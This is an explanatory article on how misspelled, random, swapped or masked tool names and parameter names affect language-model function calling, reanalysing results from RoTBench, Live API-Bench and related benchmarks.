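# How Noisy, Meaningless and Misleading Tool Names and Descriptions Affect Function Calling

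## What a model reads when it calls a tool

Function calling, or tool calling, lets a language model use outside software. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, and a separate program executes the request. An assistant built on a language model can use this to check the weather, query a customer database or issue a refund. The model reads a short text about each tool, not the tool's code. This text, called the tool schema, contains a name, a description and a list of parameters with their types.

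The model has only this text to go on, so a change of wording can change its choice even when the tool stays the same. Researchers use this to test whether a model reads the description, in the sense that its choice depends on what the description contains, or guesses from a familiar-looking name regardless of the description. They misspell a tool's name, replace it with random characters or attach it to another tool's description, and count how often the model still makes the right call.

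### From request to executed call

Suppose a user asks "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" and a developer has given the model two tools. These two tools are the candidate set, meaning the tools included in the model's input for this request.

```json
[
  {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "description": "Returns the weather forecast for a city, including rain.",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
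      "properties": {
        "city": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city"},
        "day":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["today", "tomorrow"]}
      },
      "required": ["city", "day"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "get_air_quality",
    "description": "Returns pollution levels for a city.",
    "parameters": { "...": "the same two parameters" }
  }
]
```

The parameters follow JSON Schema, a standard notation for structured data. Each has a name and a type, here a string of text, and may also have a description. The "enum" entry restricts the day to two values, and "required" lists the arguments a call must contain.

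OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides the exchange into five steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's question and the schemas. The model returns a call, which here should be `get_weather(city="Oslo", day="tomorrow")`. (The real output is a small JSON object with the same content.) The program runs the function with that name, which might query a weather service, and sends the result back to the model in a second request. The model then answers the user or calls another tool. A benchmark that included this question would store the call above as its reference call, the tool and arguments that it counts as correct. It would treat `get_air_quality` as a distractor, a wrong tool that resembles the right one.

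Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, put the same process in symbols. A tool has a name *n*, documentation *d*, parameters *p* and an executable function *e*. Given a user's query *q*, the model draws its output *s* from the distribution

P(*s* | *q*, (*n*₁, *d*₁, *p*₁), …, (*n*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *p*ₖ)).

The function *e* does not appear in that expression because the system uses it only after the model has produced a call. The system then applies *e* to the arguments and appends the result to the text from which the model continues. Before a tool's first use, the model's information about it must therefore come from *n*, *d* and *p*, or from what the model has learned about similar tools.

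The two tools in the Oslo example deliberately share their parameters, so only the name and the description tell them apart. If get_air_quality had asked for a pollutant, a model could have ruled it out from the parameter list alone. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP? (2026)* separates four factors that a model observes (the server's name and the tool's name, description and parameters) and estimates the effect of each apart from the tool's position in the list. Any of these four factors can reveal the correct tool if a test doesn't control for it.

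### A label to the software, evidence to the model

The program that runs the tools uses each tool's name as a lookup key. OpenAI's sample code compares the name in the call with the names it knows, runs the function that matches, and raises an "Unknown function" error if none does. Any other string would work as well, provided that the schema and the program both used it. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) rely on this in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. They show the model neutral names such as function_01, and an adapter translates each finished call back into the original name, so the tools don't have to change. In *RoTBench*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) likewise treat the name as essentially a label and the description as the text that governs how to use the tool.

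The lookup requires an exact match. If the schema lists get_weather, a call to getWeather or get_wether fails. Even a difference in capitalization can matter under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard through which servers offer tools to models. The model must therefore pick the right tool and then reproduce its name character by character. If it miscopies the name, the call produces an error that the program can detect. But if it picks get_air_quality instead, the name exists and the arguments fit, so the program returns pollution figures for Oslo without reporting an error.

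A tool's name is also evidence to the model of what the tool does, and it is usually good evidence. OpenAI inserts the schemas as text into the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar prompt built from the tool definitions. The word "weather" in get_weather is therefore part of the same text as the description, and the name resembles those of many functions in the model's training data. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools (2025)* found that small models gained more from names adapted to each model than from rewritten descriptions. Anthropic instead tells developers that detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in tool performance. Both can be true, since Anthropic is writing about its own, much larger models.

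A tool's name is too short to hold much information. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of `parse_data`, which might handle JSON files in one program and CSV files in another. A description has room to specify the format.

### Five changes to one schema

A perturbation deliberately changes the text of a schema without changing what the tool does. The clean condition is the same test without the change. Here are five perturbations of the weather tool, each with the call that the Oslo question now requires.

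| Change | What the model sees for the weather tool | Right call |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean condition) | `get_weather`, original description | `get_weather(city="Oslo", day="tomorrow")` |
| Typo in the name | `get_waether`, original description | `get_waether(city="Oslo", day="tomorrow")` |
| Random string as the name | `xq7_vkd`, original description | `xq7_vkd(city="Oslo", day="tomorrow")` |
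| Names swapped | `get_air_quality`, original description | `get_air_quality(city="Oslo", day="tomorrow")` |
| Parameter renamed | `get_weather`, with `location` in place of `city` | `get_weather(location="Oslo", day="tomorrow")` |
| Description reworded | `get_weather`: "Look up whether a place will be wet or dry, today or tomorrow." | `get_weather(city="Oslo", day="tomorrow")` |

The model has to copy the misspelled tool name exactly. If it corrects the typo, it returns `get_weather`, which no longer exists. The renamed parameter can cause a similar error. A model that writes the usual `city` instead of the new name has chosen the right tool, but the program cannot use its call.

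Replacing one tool's name with a random string is an easier test than it looks. With only two tools, a model can rule out get_air_quality for a question about rain and pick the other tool without reading either description. A tester has to replace both names to prevent this.

Swapping produces the least intuitive answer, so the changed lines are worth seeing together:

```json
{"name": "get_air_quality",
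 "description": "Returns the weather forecast for a city, including rain."}
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Returns pollution levels for a city."}
```

The tester changes the program's lookup table to match, so that a call to get_air_quality now fetches the forecast. Because only the names have moved, each description still fits the function that will run, and the right call follows the description. In a real system, though, a person who saw such a schema might suspect a mistake and wonder whether to trust the name or the description.

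Most of these changes resemble ones that occur in practice. A function from a company's older systems may have an internal service code instead of a name, and Hallinan and colleagues note that often only the staff know what such functions do. Programmers also abbreviate names in their own ways, as in `cal_sum`, an example from Lin and colleagues. Providers revise their schemas too, as Tajdini and colleagues point out, and may rename a field from `city` to `location`.

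Tool names can clash when one model uses several servers, because the Model Context Protocol calls for unique names only within each server. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 servers, found name collisions between 775 tools, with "search" alone on 32 servers. Some software does not run with duplicate names, and *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report in which a duplicate froze the program. The usual remedy is to add a prefix to each name. This makes the names unique in the lookup table, but it also changes the text the model reads, as any other renaming does.

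### Degrading a cue, removing it, and setting it against another

The usual measure of a perturbation's effect is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, in percentage points. How to interpret a drop depends on how the perturbation changed the cue.

Some changes only partly degrade a cue, whether that cue is the tool's name or its description. The misspelled name get_waether still suggests weather, so a model will find the right tool whether it reads or guesses. The test shows whether the model copies the misspelled name or reverts to the usual spelling, but very little about how it chose the tool. If accuracy falls when the description is reworded, the description must have mattered in some way. If accuracy holds, the model may have understood the paraphrase, or it may never have used the description.

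Other changes remove a cue, such as a tool's name or description. If random strings replace both names, only the descriptions distinguish the two tools, and a model that ignores them will be right about half the time. A high score then shows that the model can choose by description when it has to. Testers can also delete the descriptions and keep the names, or remove both. In their hardest setting, Hallinan and colleagues remove the documentation and disguise the names differently for every problem, so a model has to learn what a function does by trying it. But success without a cue doesn't show what the model does when that cue is present.

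A conflict test shows whether a model followed the name or the description, because the two point to different tools. With the swapped schema above, a model that calls get_air_quality to answer the Oslo question has followed the description, and one that calls get_weather has followed the name.

Of the three conditions, only swapping the names shows how often a model relies on descriptions. Imagine a model that goes by the description on a share *r* of requests and by the name on the rest, and that never misjudges either cue. With clean names, both cues lead to get_weather, so its accuracy is 100% whatever the value of *r*. With random names, it can use only descriptions and again scores 100%. With swapped names, its accuracy is exactly *r*. Tajdini and colleagues observe that, on a fixed set of schemas, a model that reads descriptions and one that relies on familiar names make the same calls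 and receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor reading descriptions. They class the result as shortcut learning, in which a system learns a rule that works on its training data but fails once conditions change.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) tested all of these conditions on the same two versions of Laya, a small network that answers a question about a text by scoring a list of options, each with a name and a description. One version had ordinary further training. The other was also trained on examples with altered names, some of them moved onto the wrong descriptions. The conflict test moved every name to the next option's description. The figures are percentages of 951 synthetic questions.

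| Condition | Ordinary training | Training with altered names |
|---|---|---|
| Original names and descriptions: right option | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| Descriptions deleted: right option | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| Names replaced by letters: right option | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| Names moved: chose the right description | 33.1 | 82.0 |
| Names moved: chose the right name | 58.8 | 10.9 |

The conflict test separates the two versions by almost 50 points, although their results in the first three rows are nearly identical. Those three rows alone would suggest that both versions make good use of names and descriptions. The last two rows do not add up to 100 because most questions had more than two options, so a model could pick one that had neither the right name nor the right description. Such answers are mistakes, but they do not count as evidence for either cue.

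Laya chooses among options and doesn't write out calls, so these numbers don't estimate how often a tool-calling model follows names. The logic of the comparison still applies, but a conflict test only identifies the cue that prevails, and the model may have read the other one too. Khan and colleagues also cut the connections inside the network through which each option's score draws on its description. The versions trained with altered names then went back to following the name on 56 to 58% of the questions, which shows that they had still been taking in the names but the descriptions had outweighed them.

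## Misspelled, random and shuffled names in the RoTBench experiment

In January 2024, Ye and colleagues at Fudan University released RoTBench, a benchmark that measures how well language models call tools with altered names. They made five versions of one set of requests and tools, and compared six models with three human participants. The models date from 2023, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers were still testing newer models on the benchmark in 2025. Both the failures it exposed and a weakness in its construction affect how to interpret later experiments.

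### Five versions of the same requests

The requests come from ToolEyes, an earlier evaluation system that sorts tool use into seven scenarios, including real-time search, personal life and financial transactions. Ye and colleagues drew 15 requests at random from each scenario, 105 in all, and labeled the reference calls by hand. The benchmark has 568 tools. Ye and colleagues call each version of the test an environment.

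| Environment | Change to tool names | Change to parameters | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None | 105 |
| Slight | Half the tools: inserted, missing or substituted characters, up to a third of the name | The same kinds of typo in half of each tool's parameter names | 105 + 105 |
| Medium | Half the tools: the name reversed, or a random string of up to 10 characters, with equal probability | Half of each tool's parameter names reversed, or random strings of up to 5 characters | 105 + 105 |
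| Heavy | All names shuffled among the tools | Half the tools: a new required parameter with 50% probability, and parameter names shuffled with 50% probability | 105 + 105 |
| Union | One of the tool-name changes above | One of the parameter changes above, in the same case | 105 |

In Slight, Medium and Heavy, each request appears twice, once with altered tool names and once with altered parameters. Only Union alters both in the same case. The new parameter in Heavy has a random name, and its description gives the short string to enter, so a model can't fill it in without the description. Tool descriptions stay the same in all 840 cases, so the right call always follows the description.

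The GPT and ToolLLaMA models wrote their calls as plain text in the ReAct format, with one line each for a thought, the tool's name and the arguments. The prompt included an instruction to choose from the listed tools, but the models could still write other names.

### Three chained scores

RoTBench scores a call in three stages. Let *t* be the tool the model names, *P* the set of parameters it fills in, and *c*ᵢ the value it gives to parameter *i*. A star marks the corresponding part of the reference call.

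```
tool selection            s_TS = 1 if t = t*, otherwise 0
parameter identification  s_PI = s_TS × (1 if P = P*, otherwise 0)
content filling           s_CF = s_PI × (1 if c_i = c_i* for every i, otherwise 0)
```

Because each score multiplies the one before it, a wrong tool name scores zero at all three stages, even if the arguments are perfect. In the clean setting, GPT-4 named the right tool in 80.00% of cases. It also gave the right set of parameters in 65.5% of those, and filled in every value correctly in 76.4% of the cases that remained. Its content-filling score is the product of these three rates, 40.00%. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) still uses this multiplied scoring.

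The scoring is strict because a program can't run a call that is nearly right. This strictness also means that the later scores combine several abilities. A drop in the content filling score may come entirely from the choice of tool, so tool selection is the most useful score for studying how a model uses names.

### What the models and the people scored

Each cell gives the percentage scores for tool selection, parameter identification and content filling. NexusRaven-13B-v2 is an open model trained specifically to call functions.

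| Environment | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | NexusRaven-13B-v2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.00 / 52.38 / 40.00 | 75.24 / 47.62 / 30.48 | 73.33 / 56.19 / 37.14 | 88.57 / 88.57 / 74.29 |
| Slight (typos) | 77.14 / 44.29 / 35.71 | 59.05 / 28.10 / 20.00 | 76.19 / 56.67 / 39.05 | 88.57 / 85.71 / 74.29 |
| Medium (random or reversed) | 84.29 / 53.81 / 46.19 | 69.52 / 44.29 / 30.48 | 72.38 / 50.48 / 33.81 | 88.57 / 82.86 / 71.43 |
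| Heavy (shuffled) | 60.00 / 32.86 / 25.24 | 56.19 / 24.29 / 16.19 | 62.38 / 37.62 / 30.00 | 85.71 / 80.00 / 68.57 |
| Union (mixed) | 58.10 / 39.05 / 30.48 | 53.33 / 27.62 / 18.10 | 56.19 / 37.14 / 22.86 | 85.71 / 82.86 / 71.43 |

GPT-4's tool selection score falls from 80.00 with clean names to 77.14 with typos, rises to 84.29 with random and reversed names, and then falls to 60.00 in Heavy and 58.10 in Union. GPT-3.5-turbo also does better with random and reversed names than with typos, by more than ten points. NexusRaven-13B-v2 scores slightly higher with typos than with clean names. Across all six models, tool selection falls by an average of 20.32 points from Clean to Union.

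The human figures come from three university students, who received the same tool documentation and worked independently. Their tool selection fell by only 2.86 points. But the human sample may be smaller than it appears in the table. All fifteen human scores are whole multiples of 1/35, which would be very unlikely if every student had answered all the cases in each environment. If the averages are based on 35 answers, the entire human decline is one answer. The comparison still supports the main point, that people who read the descriptions can work with bad names, but it can't establish exactly how small the effect of the names was.

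The students also missed about a quarter of the clean cases at the last stage, so a perfect score is not a realistic ceiling. Errors in the reference calls may explain some of the misses. In *ToLeaP*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) examined more than 3,000 failures on tool-calling benchmarks, including RoTBench, and traced at least 10% of them to inaccurate information in the benchmarks. Newer models score only slightly higher than GPT-4 on the clean cases. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports 83.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 82.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4 scored 80.00%.

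There are so few requests that each one accounts for almost a full percentage point in Clean and Union, and sampling error alone can move a score by several points. Results are more erratic within a single scenario, which has 15 requests. GPT-4 selected the right tool in 86.67% of cases in both Clean and Union on data-understanding tasks, but on text-generation tasks it fell from 86.67% in Clean to 46.67% in Union.

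### How a typo turns a right choice into a failed call

Surprisingly, a readable misspelling does more damage than a string of nonsense. Ye and colleagues examined the GPT models' outputs and found that this happens because the models tend to correct spelling.

In one case, a user gives GPT-3.5-turbo three names, Maria, Juan and Carlos, and asks it to predict their ages. The schema includes a tool called `predOict_aTge`, with an intact description of its function, predicting people's ages from their names. The model correctly picks this tool but writes its name as `predict_age`. No tool has that name, so a program couldn't run the call. RoTBench compares the two strings, records a wrong tool, and also gives zero for the parameters and their contents.

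GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with `get_activty_by_ye`, which it changed to `get_activity_by_type`. The tool's description mentions finding an activity "with a given type", so the model may have used the description to restore the missing letters. If so, it failed because it understood the tool and corrected its name. The two models also corrected parameter names, writing `commands` for `Nommands` and `symbols` for `ymbols`.

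Correcting misspellings helps a model understand a user who types badly, but a corrected tool name no longer exactly matches the name in the lookup. A random string avoids this problem because it has no familiar spelling for the model to restore. This would explain why both GPT models did better in Medium than in Slight.

In the Slight environment, GPT-3.5-turbo made 86 tool-selection errors in 210 cases, and such corrections caused 29 of them (33.72%). They also caused 14 of GPT-4's 48 tool-selection errors (29.17%). For parameter identification, the shares are 33.85% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 22.83% for GPT-4.

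If the program had accepted those calls, GPT-4's score with typos would have risen from 77.14 to 83.81, almost exactly its Medium score. GPT-3.5-turbo's would have risen from 59.05 to 72.86, above its Medium score and within three points of its clean score. Spelling correction is therefore enough to explain the whole gap between Slight and Medium in both models. Both models could still identify the right tool almost as well as with clean names, and they lost most of the points because they corrected the spelling of its name.

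The 29 and 14 corrections also look more serious when compared with the number of chances the models had to make them. Ye and colleagues misspelled tool names in 105 of the 210 cases, and changed only half the names in each, so the right tool had a misspelled name in about 52 cases. If nearly all the corrections involved the right tool, GPT-3.5-turbo corrected the name in more than half of those cases and GPT-4 in about a quarter.

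Models differ in how often they call tools that do not exist. Across all five environments, Ye and colleagues counted 50 such calls by GPT-3.5-turbo, 23 by GPT-4 and none by NexusRaven-13B-v2. They point out that NexusRaven builds on CodeLLaMA, a model trained on program code, and suggest that a code-based approach may help. This is plausible, since changing the spelling of a variable name in one place can break a program, but NexusRaven also received different prompts from those given to the GPT models. The two ToolLLaMA models, which are smaller and built on the general-purpose LLaMA 2, made 53 and 65 such calls.

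*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* describes small models that make this kind of error even when the schema is clean. They write plausible but nonexistent tool names, which the paper attributes to naming conventions absorbed in training. Renaming the tools to match names that Llama-3.1-8B tended to produce reduced these errors by 80% on MetaTool, another tool-selection benchmark. A typo creates the same conflict between the name in the schema and a more familiar one.

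The pattern reappears in at least one stronger model. Chen and colleagues reran RoTBench on newer systems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, selected the right tool in 77.14% of clean cases, 76.67% with random and reversed names, and only 67.62% with typos. They do not break down its errors, so spelling correction is a likely explanation rather than a demonstrated one. Llama-3.1-8B also did worse with typos than in Medium, by almost six points, while Qwen2.5-7B scored the same in both and Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better with typos. (The row labeled GPT-4o in their results repeats the 2024 figures for GPT-4 digit for digit, so it adds no new measurement.)

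The effect of such an error depends on the software around the model. RoTBench scores only one call, so it doesn't test whether a model can recover after an error message. Many systems would return "unknown function" and let the model try again. Some restrict the output to the listed names, which prevents this mistake.

### Tool names, parameter names and earlier turns

Most of the environments alter tool names and parameters in separate cases, so Ye and colleagues could compare the two kinds of change. For each, they measured how far the models' average score was from the average in the clean environment. Altered tool names lowered scores more than altered parameters did at all three stages. Altered parameters had almost no effect on tool selection.

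Part of this difference follows from the scoring. A model that gets the tool's name wrong loses all three points, while one that gets a parameter wrong loses at most two. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a bad tool name is more likely than a bad parameter name to ruin a whole call. It is weaker evidence about which kind of name models find harder. The tool selection scores do not have this problem, and they indicate that models do not need familiar parameter names to find the right tool.

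GPT-4's results in Union fit this. When it selected the right tool, it also gave the right parameters in 67% of cases, compared with 65% in Clean, even though Union alters the parameters in every case. The requests for which it still found the right tool may have been easier, which would raise its scores at the later stages. Even so, nearly all of its loss in Union occurs at the first stage, tool selection.

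Tasks in RoTBench can take several calls, so Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the third turn of each interaction after supplying the first two. Its content-filling score rose by an average of 22.91 points across the five environments. The scores also varied more between environments, with their standard deviation rising from 8.14 to 12.56.

Ye and colleagues conclude that examples improve performance but not robustness. Performance clearly improved, with the average rising from about 35.5 to 58.4. Because the average changed, the conclusion about robustness depends on how the spread is measured. Relative to the average, the spread barely changed, from 23% before to 21% after. Examples raised performance by roughly the same proportion in good and bad environments, so sensitivity to names stayed about the same.

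GPT-4's gain may not extend to tool selection in newer models. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports that on the clean version, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tool selection score fell from 83.3% on the first turn to 64.3% on the third, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 79.1% to 71.4%. But once they had the right tool, both models identified its parameters more reliably on the third turn than on the first. A model can see from two earlier calls how arguments should look, but the next step may need a different tool.

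### The environments differ in dose as well as kind

Ye and colleagues rank their environments from least to most noisy, ending with Union, and average scores are lowest in Heavy and Union. But the ranking combines how badly a change damages a name with how many cases contain the change.

Consider only the right tool, the one that the reference call names. In Slight and Medium, tool names change in half the cases, and in those cases only half the tools get new names. The right tool is therefore renamed in

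1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

of all cases. In the other three quarters it keeps its original name. In Heavy, tool names also change in half the cases, but there every name moves, so the right tool has a new name in about 1/2 of all cases. (The true share is slightly lower, because a random shuffle of *k* names leaves any given name in place with probability 1/*k*.) Union changes tool names in every case. If typos, random or reversed names and shuffling each supply a third of those changes, the share is

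1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.

A model could thus lose more points in Heavy than in Medium simply because twice as many cases are affected. Dividing each accuracy drop by the share of cases in which the right tool has a new name corrects for this by estimating the drop within those cases alone. This assumes that altered parameters do not affect tool selection, which Ye and colleagues found to be nearly true, and that the names of the other tools make no difference, which is more doubtful.

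| Environment | Right tool renamed | Six models: drop | Six models: drop in affected cases | GPT-4: drop | GPT-4: drop in affected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 25% | 5.4 | 22 | 2.9 | 11 |
| Medium | 25% | 4.2 | 17 | −4.3 | −17 |
| Heavy | 50% | 18.0 | 36 | 20.0 | 40 |
| Union | 67% | 20.3 | 30 | 21.9 | 33 |

For the average model, the published drop in Heavy is more than four times the drop in Medium. After the correction, it is about twice as large. Shuffled names are still the most damaging change, but by a much smaller margin, and Union no longer has the largest drop. Union's low score is due more to the number of altered cases than to the severity of each alteration.

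GPT-4's 60.00% in Heavy is an average over 105 cases with shuffled tool names and 105 with altered parameters. If it scored its usual 80% on the cases with altered parameters, it must have scored about 40% on those with shuffled names, half its clean accuracy. Reading 60% as its accuracy under shuffled names therefore underestimates the drop by half. The same calculation on the figures from Chen and colleagues gives about 41% for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-32B.

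Two checks support this reconstruction. Ye and colleagues mention that models did better in Union than in the part of Heavy with shuffled tool names, which would make no sense if Union were simply the hardest environment. The arithmetic also roughly predicts the Union score. It implies that the average model is 59% accurate with misspelled tool names, 62% with random or reversed ones and 34% with shuffled ones. An equal mixture of the three would score 51.7%, close to the measured Union average of 49.8%.

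The figure of −17 for GPT-4 in Medium needs more caution. Taken literally, it means that GPT-4 selected the right tool 97% of the time when that tool's name was nonsense, against 80% when the name was clear. That is an implausibly large benefit from nonsense names. The rise from 80.00 to 84.29 amounts to nine cases out of 210, and dividing such a small difference by a quarter also multiplies any chance variation in it by four. When Chen and colleagues reran ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2, one of the original six models, its Medium score was 4.28 points lower than in 2024, so repeating the same test on the same model can change a score by about as much as GPT-4's apparent gain. It is safer to conclude only that random and reversed names did GPT-4 no measurable harm.

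### Do models rely mainly on names?

RoTBench never alters a tool's description. Ye and colleagues explain this choice by saying that models understand tools primarily through the names of tools and parameters, not through the documentation. They present this as a discovery, but a benchmark that leaves every description unchanged can't test it directly. Their results with altered names allow an indirect test.

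GPT-4's score rose from 80 to 84.29 in the Medium environment, where the right tool has a random string for a name in a quarter of the cases. If GPT-4 chose by name alone, it would fail most of those cases, and its score could fall to about 60. By the same reasoning, NexusRaven-13B-v2 lost 1 of a possible 18 points, and GPT-3.5-turbo lost 6 of a possible 19. The remark fits ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 much better, since it lost 11 of a possible 18. As a general statement about language models, the remark was already too broad for the six that Ye and colleagues tested.

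The test is weaker than it looks, though, because Medium gives a model several ways to choose a tool without using descriptions. Half of the renamed tools have reversed names, and a model that can read `rehtaew_teg` backward can still use the name as a cue. Half of the tools in each altered case keep their original names, so a model can guess by elimination, as in the two-tool weather example. And when the right tool keeps its name, it stands out because many of its distractors have been renamed.

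Heavy provides the stronger evidence for the remark. GPT-4 coped in Medium, where the names contained no information, but made only about half as many correct choices in Heavy, where the names belonged to other tools. The descriptions were the same in both environments and were evidently good enough to identify the right tool, so a model that gave them priority would have been right as often in Heavy as in Medium. RoTBench records only whether the choice was right, not which wrong tool the model called, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with the misleading names.

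The more recent *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports first-turn tool selection scores for Llama-3.1-8B of 58.1% in Clean, 37.1% with typos, 31.9% in Medium and 48.6% in Heavy. The paper concludes that names are the primary cue and that even a wrong name helps a model if it looks like a real one. But a model that chose tools by the meaning of their names should do worst when those meanings mislead it. Heavy shuffles all the names in half the cases, so such a model would fail nearly all of that half and score about 29%. Llama-3.1-8B scored almost 20 points higher.

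The fall in Medium, on the other hand, is too large. The right tool's name changes in only a quarter of the cases, so even complete failure on all of them would cost about 14.5 points, and the model lost 26. Something other than the loss of a cue must have contributed. Chen and colleagues tested the same model, and the contrast is informative:

| Llama-3.1-8B, tool selection | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy |
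|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* | 58.1 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | 64.8 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 48.1 |

The two evaluations' scores are within a point of each other on shuffled names but differ by 31 points on random and reversed ones. Shuffled names are ordinary names that a model can write without difficulty. Since the gap is largely confined to strange strings, it suggests that the model had trouble producing an acceptable call rather than choosing a tool. Differences in the prompt, or in how each team extracted the tool's name from the output, could explain the gap. Format errors were common in the first evaluation, where forcing Qwen2.5-7B to produce valid output raised its clean score from 49.5% to 78.1%.

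## Meaningless names and the work left to descriptions

RoTBench gave nonsense names to only half the tools in each altered case. A stricter test makes every candidate tool's name meaningless. Its result depends on whether the model uses the descriptions and whether they contain enough information to identify the right tool.

In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) ran this stricter test on three collections of tools, replacing every tool's name with a label such as FUNC_7 and keeping the descriptions. Success fell by about 3% on one collection and to almost zero on the other two. The models were the same, so the difference must come from the tools or the tasks.

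### One set of databases, three sets of tools

Elder and colleagues at IBM started from BIRD-SQL, a public collection of questions about real databases. Each question comes with a query in SQL, the standard database language, that retrieves the answer. The researchers turned these queries into tool calls in three ways. One question, about the members of a student club, is "What's Angela Sanders's major?"

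In SLOT-BIRD, the model has seven general-purpose tools. To find the major of a member named Angela Sanders, it calls `filter_data` once for the first name and again for the last name, then calls `retrieve_data` to get the major. SEL-BIRD replaces `filter_data` with narrower tools such as `select_data_equal_to` and `select_data_greater_than`, and it has a separate retrieval tool for each column. REST-BIRD has a dedicated tool for almost every question, so one call is enough.

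| Collection | Tools shown per question | Calls needed per question | Right answers, original names | Right answers, masked names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT-BIRD | 7 | 2.7 | 6–15% | close to 0 |
| SEL-BIRD | 49 | 2.9 | 5–17% | close to 0 |
| REST-BIRD | 125 | 1 | 32–50% | about 3% lower |

The ranges for original names cover agents built on four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. In each of up to ten rounds, the agent makes one call, receives the result and decides what to do next. In the masked condition, the parameters also have meaningless names, such as ARG_1.

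REST-BIRD has by far the longest candidate lists. A random pick from 125 tools would be right less than 1% of the time, so agents that kept nearly all their success there must have chosen tools by description. One tool from each collection helps explain why the results were so different in the other two.

| Collection | Original name | How its description begins |
|---|---|---|
| SLOT-BIRD | `sort_data` | "Sort data by the values associated with the chosen key" |
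| SEL-BIRD | `sort_data_ascending` | "Sort data by the values associated with the chosen key" |
| REST-BIRD | `get_free_meal_count_ratio_v1_bird_california_schools_get` | "Get free meal count ratio for a given county" |

The REST-BIRD description repeats nearly everything in the name, so masking the name removes very little information. A tester also has to hide the web path in the tool's definition, which ends in `free_meal_count_ratio`. REST-BIRD's descriptions are also unusually easy to match to questions. Elder and colleagues used a language model, Mistral-Large, to generate a tool for each database question, so a description tends to resemble the question that calls for it.

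In SEL-BIRD, the tool name contains information that the description lacks. Elder and colleagues made `sort_data_ascending` by fixing the sort order of `sort_data`, but they kept the general tool's description, which doesn't mention ascending order. If `sort_data_descending` inherited the same description, renaming the two tools FUNC_12 and FUNC_13 makes them indistinguishable, and even a perfect reader would pick the right one only half the time. Trying both would hardly help, because these tools save their output to a file and return only the file's location.

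That explanation doesn't work as well for SLOT-BIRD, where the description of `sort_data` is clear enough to distinguish it from six other tools. The masked parameters may have caused part of the drop in performance. The description refers to a parameter called `key_name`, but no parameter has that name after masking. SLOT-BIRD questions also require more than three arguments on average, compared with 1.4 in REST-BIRD.

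Longer chains of calls make any weakness worse, but they can't explain a fall to zero. Suppose masking took GPT-4o from 50% to 47% on REST-BIRD, where each question needs one call. Each call would then be 0.94 times as likely to succeed as before, and a SLOT-BIRD task with 2.7 calls would be

0.94^2.7 ≈ 0.85

times as likely. GPT-4o's success rate on SLOT-BIRD would fall from 15% to about 13%.

The agents also rarely succeeded on SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD with the original names, so their accuracy had little room to fall. With those same names, models called without the agent loop failed mostly because they could not produce a properly structured sequence of calls. A fall from 15% to nearly zero means almost complete failure, but it is a smaller drop in accuracy than the 20 points GPT-4 lost under RoTBench's shuffled names.

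Elder and colleagues conclude that developers should use vocabulary from their own domain when they build tools. The contrast between REST-BIRD and SEL-BIRD supports the more specific advice that a description should contain whatever distinguishes the tool from similar tools, even if the name already contains it.

### Checking that the descriptions were good enough

A poor score with masked names is evidence against a model only if the descriptions were sufficient. One way to check is to find another model that succeeds with the same schemas.

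In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Lin and colleagues made such a comparison using xLAM-1B-fc, a small function-calling model from Salesforce, and Seal-Tools, a benchmark with 4,076 automatically generated tools. With the original names, the model's F1 score for choosing functions, which penalizes both missed and mistaken choices, was 90.7 out of 100. When they replaced the function and parameter names with random strings, its performance "dropped significantly". Their own model, Hammer, which was trained with masked names, lost much less. The descriptions must therefore have contained enough information for a model to do better than xLAM-1B-fc did.

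Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to overreliance on names. That is likely, but a small model may also have trouble writing random strings, as Llama-3.1-8B seemed to in one run of RoTBench. The type of meaningless label may also matter. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) compared several types for the objects in a puzzle game played by Claude Opus. The model solved 26 of 40 games with single-letter names and 24 of 40 with pronounceable nonsense words. The difference is too small to rank the two, but the nonsense words also led the model to invent rules that the game did not have, perhaps because a string such as "mifkand" looks as if it should mean something.

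Both masking tests also change function names and parameter names together, so their results can't show how much each contributes. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) is better designed for this purpose because it has separate conditions for new tool names, new argument names, reworded descriptions, and all three together. Every list has at most ten tools, which keeps prompt length from confounding the comparison.

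### Opaque names and newer models

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven newer models on 16 tools sampled from 40 they had written. The tools run locally and always return the same output for the same arguments. Each model received 48 requests, first with the original schemas and then with altered ones.

Some of the tools are very similar. In one request, a user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time". The right tool is `calculate_route`, and the distractor is `estimate_travel_time`. Both take the same parameters, as do the two tools in the Oslo example.

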